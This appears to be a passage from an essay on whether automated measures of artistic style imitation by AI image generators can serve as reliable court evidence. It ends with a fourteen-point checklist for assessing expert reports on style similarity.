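Moayeri and colleagues think an automatic measure of style imitation could help judges and juries decide more quickly and consistently, without replacing them. Courts have relied on qualitative impressions of similarity, and the results vary from case to case, with some fictional characters receiving protection and others not. The researchers expect this to cause more trouble as AI imitates artists on a much larger scale. They also think the measure's result has to be understandable, so they doubt that a CSD score alone would carry much weight in court.

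The argument for using a program to measure style is strongest when human judgement is unreliable, as it was when ordinary listeners judged the music cases. A program is also easier to check than an expert's impression, because the other side can rerun it on the same files and look for mistakes.

But a program that always gives the same answer also repeats its mistakes, so CSD would confuse Levitan with Shishkin in every trial. Different programs disagree with each other, as the owner of the de Brécy Tondo found. Court decisions also vary because judges disagree about whether style is protected. Better measurement cannot settle that disagreement, though it could keep judges from reaching different conclusions about the same likeness.

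A more serious objection is that a score does not settle the legal question and looks more precise than it is. ArtSavant's sample report for Canaletto gives 88.37% as the share of his works that the software recognised and 70.34% as the share of generated pictures that showed his style more than anyone else's. If the first figure came from 38 works out of 43, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 95%, and the decimals would be meaningless. The report also places Canaletto in the "top 83.6% percentile" of artists for recognisability. A juror could take this to mean that he is easier to recognise than most artists, or only that he is not in the bottom sixth.

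Mukherjee and Chang accept that their test answers only the factual question of whether two sets of works differ. They leave the choice of works to legal argument, along with considerations such as whether the two sides compete in the same market. This answers the objection well, as long as the expert respects the limit. However, they also mistakenly suggest that a fact-finder could use the test's p-value "at a chosen standard of proof". A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two sets have the same source, whereas a standard of proof concerns how probable the claim is after hearing all the evidence. In the worked example, most findings could be right or wrong at the same false positive rate, depending on how many complaints were justified.

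They also argue for measurement on the grounds that people have become unreliable judges. In the research they cite, people could tell AI-generated art from human art only about 58% of the time, and a Midjourney picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 from a judge who had not realised how it was made. But this evidence concerns whether people can tell that a machine made a picture, not whether they can recognise whose style it follows. Where the legal test is what ordinary viewers or buyers recognise, the court has to establish what they recognise, and a score can't override that.

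Numbers are therefore most useful for narrow questions that a court cannot easily answer by looking, such as whether the output is closer to the claimant's work than to the nearest competitor's, and how often that would happen by chance. An expert's answer is easier to defend as a range, reported with the controls, than as a single percentage for "similarity". The draft note to Rule 707 suggests that judges also tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. That instruction would make sense for a style score whether or not the rule is adopted.

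### A checklist for judging a report on style imitation

1. **Claim.** Does the expert say whether the test concerns likeness of style, copying of one work, the source of the likeness or recognition by the public? Evidence for one of these does not prove another.
2. **Near-copies.** Did the expert search for them first and count them separately? If not, a few replicas may account for a high style score.
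3. **Authentic works.** Can the score tell the artist's real works from those of the closest competitor? If it can't, disregard what it shows about that artist, whichever side it favours.
4. **Comparison group.** Does it include followers and close colleagues, and did the other side have a chance to name some? Ask the artist's gallery or publisher who is missing.
5. **No match.** Could the test have answered "none of these"? If not, a first place may mean only that the other candidates fitted worse.
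6. **Prompts and model.** Does the expert give the exact prompts, the version and the date, and say whether the service changed or refused any names?
7. **Outputs.** Does the number of pictures or songs scored equal the number generated, after subtracting the near-copies and failures that the expert lists?
8. **Controls.** How often did the artist rank first when the prompt left out the name, or named someone else? A rate close to the one with the name points to the genre or the wording of the prompt.
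9. **Settings.** Did the expert fix the network, image size, reference pool and formula before seeing the results, and use the same ones throughout?
10. **Errors.** What is the false positive rate, how many cases does it rest on, and did those cases resemble this one? An accuracy figure for random pairs of artists is not an answer.
11. **Strength.** Does the expert give a likelihood ratio, or the two rates needed to calculate one? Distrust any report that turns a false positive rate of 5% into 95% certainty.
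12. **Repetition.** Does the other side have the files and software it needs to run the test again, and has anyone independent of the developer tested the method?
13. **Features.** Can a specialist name the features that the output shares with the artist's works, and find them in works that the software did not use?
14. **Conclusion.** Does the expert stop at what the test measured? Whether the output infringes is for the court to decide.
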